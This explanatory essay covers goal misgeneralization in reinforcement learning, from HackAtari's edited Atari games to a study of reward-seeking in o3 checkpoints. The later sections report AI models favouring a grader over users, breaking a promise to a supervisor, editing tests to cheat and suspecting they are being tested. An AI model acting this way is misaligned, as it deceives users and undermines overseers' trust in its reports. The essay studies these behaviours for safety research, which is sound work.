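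LIBERO's Goal suite shows that a benchmark can make the instruction necessary simply by setting ten tasks in one scene. In *LangForce*, the ordinary model scored 97.4% on this suite, and the model without instructions scored 9.8%. But each object stays near its usual place, so a model can still link an object's name to a location instead of recognizing the object. Moving the objects tests for this, and it requires no new objects or skills if the arm can reach the new positions.

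The same approach would work in BabyAI or OGBench. A designer could hold out pairings as well as goals, so that a familiar word appears with an unfamiliar colour, or a familiar target state requires an unfamiliar movement of the arm. The tester would then record what the agent went for first, as Brown and Young did in their mazes.

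## Atari games made simpler: the HackAtari tests

An Atari game gives the agent no instruction that a tester could swap, so testers have to change the game itself to find out what an agent has learned. For over a decade, researchers have trained agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduces altered versions of these games for testing trained agents. Many of the alterations make a game easier without changing the reward rule, yet agents' scores often collapse. This is good evidence that agents depend on accidental features of the original games, but much weaker evidence that they pursue the wrong goal.

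### Editing a game's memory

The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes the numbers that a game keeps in memory while it runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars and cells 33 to 43 control their movement. Setting all the colour cells to 0 turns every car black, and setting all the movement cells to the same number makes the cars drive in line. The right cell is sometimes harder to find. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50, but the game recalculates cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle.

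HackAtari can edit a game at every step or only at the start of an episode, and it can replace the reward. It began with 50 variations on 16 games and had grown to more than 224 variations on more than 33 games when Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used it to compare agents with people in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to test agents on edited versions of the games they trained on, 13 in all.

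### Pong with a lazy opponent

In Pong, the agent's paddle guards the right side of the screen and a computer-controlled paddle guards the left. A player scores by getting the ball past the other paddle, and the first to reach 21 wins, so the final point difference runs from −21 to 21. The computer moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height indicates the ball's height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a correlation of more than 99% between the two heights.

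They noticed this because they had built an agent whose decisions people can read. It receives the positions of objects and the distances between them, and its final policy is a decision tree. In Pong, the agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide. Heat maps of what mattered to ordinary agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not reveal the problem.

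The "lazy enemy" edit keeps the opponent's paddle still from when it hits the ball until the agent hits the ball back. During that time, the opponent's height no longer indicates where the ball is. The ball, the scoring and the agent's controls stay the same, so returning the ball is still the best policy.

In the 2024 HackAtari tests, agents trained on ordinary Pong with PPO, the algorithm used in the CoinRun experiments, averaged 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. PPO agents trained against the lazy opponent averaged 18.1, so the edited game is no harder to win. Blüml and colleagues found a similar drop in five of the six kinds of agent they tested, whose scores fell from between 5 and 20 to between −13 and −18. The sixth, IMPALA, which has a larger network, fell only from 9 to 6. Two versions of PPO that saw the objects without the background still scored 12 against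 the lazy opponent. Agents trained on ordinary Pong can therefore learn the shortcut, but not all of them do.

### Agents and people on the same edits

Blüml and colleagues tested six deep learning methods (DQN, C51, i-DQN, MDQN, PPO and IMPALA) on 17 games and 32 edited versions. They trained the PPO agents themselves and downloaded pretrained agents for the other methods. None of the agents had been trained on the edited versions.

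For comparison, they tested 160 non-expert players recruited online and kept the results of 128. Each person practiced one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an edited version for 15 minutes each, with a bonus for high scores. The table gives typical scores on both versions of eight of these games.

| Game and edit | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
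| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
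| Bank Heist, two banks become police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell only in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 games, and the other methods did worse. Agents that received a list of objects instead of an image were mostly unaffected by colour changes, but they too failed on many edits that changed the gameplay.

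The main comparison uses relative change. If M is a player's score and R is the score of random play on the same version, then

change = [(M_edited − R_edited) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|.

Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so PPO's change is (5.6 − 38.6)/38.6, or −85%, and people's is about +55%. These percentages measure adaptation rather than overall skill. In the simplified version, people finished at −12 and PPO at −15, a much smaller gap than the percentages suggest, and IMPALA easily beat the people in both versions.

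The human players also had advantages over the agents. They all played the edited version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, so some of their improvement may be ordinary learning, but the agents could not learn during the test. The study's sample information page for Freeway included a hint the agents never got, that all the cars are stopped. Neither advantage explains why an agent that crosses a busy road 31 times manages only 8 crossings when the traffic is stopped.

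### What an easier game rules out

Most earlier tests of this kind made games more complicated. When an agent's score falls on a harder game, the added difficulty may fully explain the drop, since people would do worse too. Blüml and colleagues instead consider edits that make a game no harder. If an agent's score still falls, difficulty can't explain the drop, so the agent's success must have depended on something the edit changed.

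The argument is strong, but its first premise depends on what "easier" means. Blüml and colleagues mean that people do at least as well, but people already know that ladders are for climbing. Retraining agents on an edited game better measures how easy it is for them. In the 2024 tests, Delfosse and Blüml's team also trained PPO agents directly on each edited game.

| Game and edit | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the edit | Trained and tested on the edit |
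|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Freeway, cars in line | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four rows, the algorithm can master the edited game nearly as well as the original, or better. Difficulty therefore can't explain those drops, even in Boxing, where the edit made people play worse. In the last two rows, people's scores rose more than fivefold, but PPO learned nothing from 10 million frames of either edited game. Removing the monkeys makes the game safer, but with none to punch, an untrained kangaroo probably has to reach the top of the level before it earns any points, which makes rewards much harder to discover.

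The argument also doesn't rule out unfamiliarity as an explanation. Ice floes that stay still are easy to jump on, but an agent that has only seen moving ones may respond to them almost at random. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) ran a useful controlled comparison in *The Indoor-Training Effect*. They made 60 versions of small Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout games by changing the layout, the behaviour of the ghosts or the opposing paddle, or the amount of random noise in the dynamics. They then tested two agents on the same changed version, one trained on it and one trained on a different version.

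Agents that had not trained on the test version of a game often outscored agents that had. In Pac-Man, for example, agents trained with randomly moving ghosts scored higher against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. Changing the opponent is therefore not enough to make an agent's score collapse. The result seemed to depend on whether the two agents had tried the same actions in the same situations during training. The less their experience overlapped, the more likely the agent trained on the test version was to score higher.

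Most of the agents in Bono and colleagues' study kept a table of values for exact game states, so the results may not carry over to networks that learn from images. But the finding suggests an explanation for Pong. In ordinary play, the opponent is rarely far from the ball's height while the ball approaches the agent, so the agent gets little practice at the situation that the lazy opponent constantly creates.

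### Edits that change what pays

Some HackAtari edits, such as the lazy opponent, the still ice and the red boxer, don't change how points are scored. Others change the reward rule, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse play. In River Raid, a flying game, one edit makes the agent lose 80 points for shooting a fuel depot instead of earning 20. An agent that played exactly as before and shot 50 depots would score 5,000 points less. PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 7,972, but the total doesn't show how much of the drop came from worse flying. Agents trained on the original game got no indication that shooting depots now lost points, so this is a hidden reward change, like the red and blue buttons without a lamp.

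The comparison with people includes two edits of this kind. The Bank Heist edit adds police cars and sets the reward for a robbery at 50 points. The Asterix edit is officially described as only replacing the hero with Obelix, but random play scores 219 on the original and 2,063 on the edit, so the edit must also award more points. People's scores on Asterix rose fifteenfold with the edit, from 1,358 to 20,384, and much of that rise may come from the higher point values.

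Kangaroo is a harder case because the edit keeps the reward rule but removes its main source of points. According to the game's manual, the mother kangaroo should climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. She also gets points for punching monkeys, which in the 2024 tests was worth 4.5 times as much as the rescue. An agent that stays on the bottom floor and punches monkeys has therefore learned what the rule rewards. Because that rule doesn't match the designers' intention, Delfosse and Sztwiertnia's team treats Kangaroo as a case of ill-defined reward, separate from the misaligned goal they see in Pong. When the monkeys are removed, an agent that was after those points can no longer earn them, so its score of 0 isn't evidence of a proxy goal.

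### A wrong cue or a wrong goal

*HackAtari* equates shortcut learning in reinforcement learning with goal misgeneralization, and gives Pong as a second example alongside CoinRun. The two ideas overlap, but a shortcut is a way of choosing actions, while a goal is something the agent can bring about in different ways. On levels it had never seen, the CoinRun agent jumped over obstacles to reach the wrong place, whereas a score of −15 in Pong shows only that the agent missed the ball.

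At least three kinds of agent could get that score:

- one that aims to be level with the opponent's paddle, whatever the ball does
- one that aims to return the ball but judges its height from the opponent
- one that the change has thrown off completely, so that it moves erratically

Recording both paddles' heights would show whether an agent is moving erratically. If its paddle settles level with the opponent's wherever the opponent stops, the agent is still controlling its movements. The readable decision tree makes this likely for one agent, but the published scores don't establish it for the others.

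The first two are harder to tell apart because they make the same moves. Shah and colleagues count a failure as a wrong goal only if the agent is capable of the intended one, so the tester needs to know whether it can play from the ball alone. Delfosse and Sztwiertnia's team came close to testing this when they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Scores fell to the level of random play, although an agent they trained without any information about the opponent played well in both versions. The ordinary agents had apparently never learned to follow the ball, which makes Pong look more like a capability failure than a wrong goal.

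That isn't quite conclusive, since an agent whose only goal was to stay level with the opponent would also fail once the opponent vanished. A better test would be to train an agent on ordinary Pong, hiding the opponent in some episodes, until it could win whether or not the opponent was visible. The agent would then face the lazy opponent. If it still lined up with the frozen paddle, even though the ball was visible and it had shown it could follow the ball, it would meet Shah and colleagues' condition. If it returned the ball instead, the original agents probably failed because they lacked a skill.

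Pong may be a poor place to look for goals. A paddle can only move up or down, so a reflex ("if the opponent is higher, move up") and a goal ("be level with the opponent") produce identical paths. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, which depends on whether a goal explains a path better than a reflex does, would have little evidence to separate them. Games that require a route provide more evidence. In edited Kangaroo, a tester could check whether the agent still goes to where monkeys used to arrive and punches when none are there. In Freeway, the chicken may be waiting for the parked cars to move, which would be a bad habit in an agent that still has the goal of crossing. This guess fits the result from another version that stops the cars, apparently at the edge of the road, where PPO's score rose to 39.

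Such records are now easier to make. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so a tester can read every object's position at each step and edit the rules directly. By editing memory, a tester can mostly just switch things off, but with the new code they can also move Kangaroo's ladders or penalize punching. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games again lost points under most edits, including simplifications. The team warns that some edits change the objective or the best policy, and recommends reporting changes of appearance, dynamics and reward separately. Its proposed measures are still the original score, the edited score and the difference between them, so a tester who wants to identify an agent's goal would also have to record where the agent went.

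## Separating the grader's wishes from the user's in a language model

A language model can also learn a proxy goal. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores its answers, for instance by running tests on its code. Doing what the grader rewards and doing what the user wants usually lead to the same answer, so a high score doesn't show which goal the model is pursuing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which these goals conflict and applies it to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, uses the CoinRun agent that learned to run right to introduce the problem.

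Reward-seeking is a proxy goal, measured by how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. It differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could rig its unit tests but doesn't because a grader would probably notice. This model seeks reward without hacking, and it would score highly on an ordinary benchmark.

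A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is following what it thinks the grader wants instead of what the user asked for. For example, a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. But a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, so Højmark's team wanted a test based on behaviour.

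### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The test changes what the model believes about the grader but keeps the task the same. The researchers used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a world where a chosen fact is true. They then trained the model under test on these documents, a technique called synthetic document finetuning. In one world, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to Python code that builds lists with comprehensions, a compact one-line form, while users prefer explicit loops. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents describe what each party prefers but never how an AI model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

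If G is the grader, D the other party and f a coding style, the measure is

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − R(G prefers the opposite, D prefers f),

where R is how often the model's code uses f. The table shows the gap for four invented models.

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops | Comprehensions when the preferences are swapped | Grader gap, in points |
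|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 |
| Follows the users | 0% | 100% | −100 |
| Ignores both and keeps its own habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Would follow the grader, but didn't absorb the documents | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The subtraction removes the effect of the model's ordinary habits, much as the invisible coin accounted for coins that the CoinRun agent hit by accident. But the subtraction can't distinguish the last two models.

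An earlier version of the test planted only one party's preference, and it failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. It learned from the documents that a fictional EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that serves users might likewise infer that they want whatever the grader rewards. Giving the two parties opposite preferences prevents that inference.

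The researchers used three pairs of styles: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. They compared the grader with LLM users in general, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional EU law. They report most gaps in log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), because a rate R near 0 or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about the same as one from 90% to 96%.

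### The gap grew during o3's training

The four versions of o3 were checkpoints saved at different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or EU law. The estimated probability that the gap had grown was 1.000 in all three cases. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but on a set of ethical dilemmas the probability that the model had moved towards the grader at the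 users' expense was only 17%.

Disagreement about quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested conflicts between honesty and finishing the task. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can complete its work only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap, in points |
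|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the lying, but that honesty may last only as long as the belief does. The gap also widened between the two checkpoints in a second test, where the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

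### Models with a known goal

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps pointed to the intended party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, since the unmodified model leaned towards the grader even more.

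Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models that it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in the version based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. It was 15 points in the version based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood's impression was that the training had affected the Kimi model less, which fits the smaller increase.

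### A belief is harder to check than a coin

Langosco and colleagues changed the level by moving the coin but kept the same agent, whereas in the coding test the researchers keep the same task and change the agent. Both tests separate two aims that coincided in training. The coding test has the advantage that a loop is about as easy to write as a comprehension, so a model that chooses the grader's style hasn't failed for lack of skill.

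The disadvantage is that a model's beliefs have to be inferred, whereas anyone can see where a coin is. When the researchers quizzed the four o3 checkpoints, all of them recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly and the other parties' preferences at high rates. But a model that passes a quiz may not use the information while it codes. In their written reasoning, later checkpoints generally mentioned the planted preferences more often, and almost always the grader's. The growing gap might therefore partly reflect better recall.

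To test this, the researchers recalculated the gap using only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The probability that the gap had grown was still at least 0.997 for every pair that included the grader. But on each of the ten tasks added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the control is weaker than it appears from that probability. The gap also grew when they used plain percentages, kept garbled answers in the data, or compared answers with reasoning of similar length.

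A model's goal can distort its answers to the quiz meant to help measure that goal. The model trained to please OpenAI's leadership correctly stated EU law's preference only 27% of the time. After training on the same EU documents without the competing ones, it was right every time. When the quiz was repeated, the leadership-pleasing model recalled both preferences in 18% of its answers about EU law and then gave the leadership's, apparently to please them.

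A language model may also suspect that it is being tested, which a CoinRun agent can't do. The researchers tried a simpler version of the test that states the conflicting preferences in the prompt. Both o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late one didn't consistently lean further. For GPT-5.5, a more recent model, adding one odd line that hinted at a hidden test changed the gap between grader and users from +40 points to −5 when the preferences were in the user's message. In one case, its reasoning included speculation about whether the conflict was a "trap".

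Finetuning keeps the conflict out of the prompt. The researchers scanned about 80,000 answers from finetuned models for signs of suspicion and found one, in which a model considered whether the planted information was a red herring. The scan could only detect doubts that the models wrote down.

They prefer finetuning partly because it shows reward-seeking rising over training, as they expected, while the prompt version does not. That reason is somewhat circular. The results from Redwood's models are better support because another team had trained those models and the expected direction was clear in advance.

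Højmark and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short, simple tasks. A party they didn't include might influence the model more than the grader does. They didn't check broadly whether finetuning had changed the models in unintended ways, and they had to revise the documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably.

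This last point matters for a replication attempt on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) found no such effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the planted beliefs may not have influenced its coding, as with the last model in the table of invented examples. Højmark's team warns that a null result on a new model could have either explanation.

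### Why more varied training may not help

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that it never directly rewards. In a toy experiment from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on an action's quality, but a separate trait was correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. The habit of going right in CoinRun presumably spread the same way.

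Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for such changes. It predicts that, with the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

When the number of training episodes is fixed, adding environments leaves fewer episodes in which to practice a trick that works in only one of them. Suppose 10,000 episodes are spread evenly over the environments. With 10 environments, the trick can be practiced in at most 1,000 episodes, and with 1,000 environments, in at most 10. A strategy that works in every environment can be practiced in all 10,000 episodes in both cases.

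*Physics of RL* analyses a separate toy model and proposes a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The o3 results don't test either prediction, because the later checkpoints had more training, not the same amount spread over more environments.

More varied training removes a proxy goal only where it separates that proxy from the true goal. In CoinRun, placing a few coins at random largely corrected the agent's goal because those levels separated the coin from the right-hand end. A thousand new wall colours would have left "go right" as successful as before. In the same way, a developer can add chess problems, essays and legal questions to a language model's training, and "do what the grader rewards" will succeed on all of them.

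Working out what the user wants and doing it is as general a strategy as seeking reward, so variety alone doesn't determine which one the model learns. If the grader is always right, both strategies earn the same reward, and the model's starting tendencies and inductive biases determine which it learns.

If the grader is sometimes wrong, training favours the proxy goal of satisfying the grader over the intended goal of satisfying the user. In the coin and cheese experiments, the reward matched the designer's goal, so an agent that pursued a proxy lost some reward on levels where the two goals differed. When a language model's grader and user disagree, the grader determines the reward, so those tasks penalise the intended goal. If they make up 2% of tasks, a model that always satisfies the grader scores 1.0, and one that always satisfies the user scores 0.98.

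Correcting the grader would remove that penalty, but it would also make the two aims agree again, so the reward would favor neither. Højmark and colleagues add that a reward-seeker might respond by updating its beliefs about what earns reward, without changing its goal. Testers have more freedom than trainers, because they can make the grader's wishes conflict with the user's without rewarding the model for following either.
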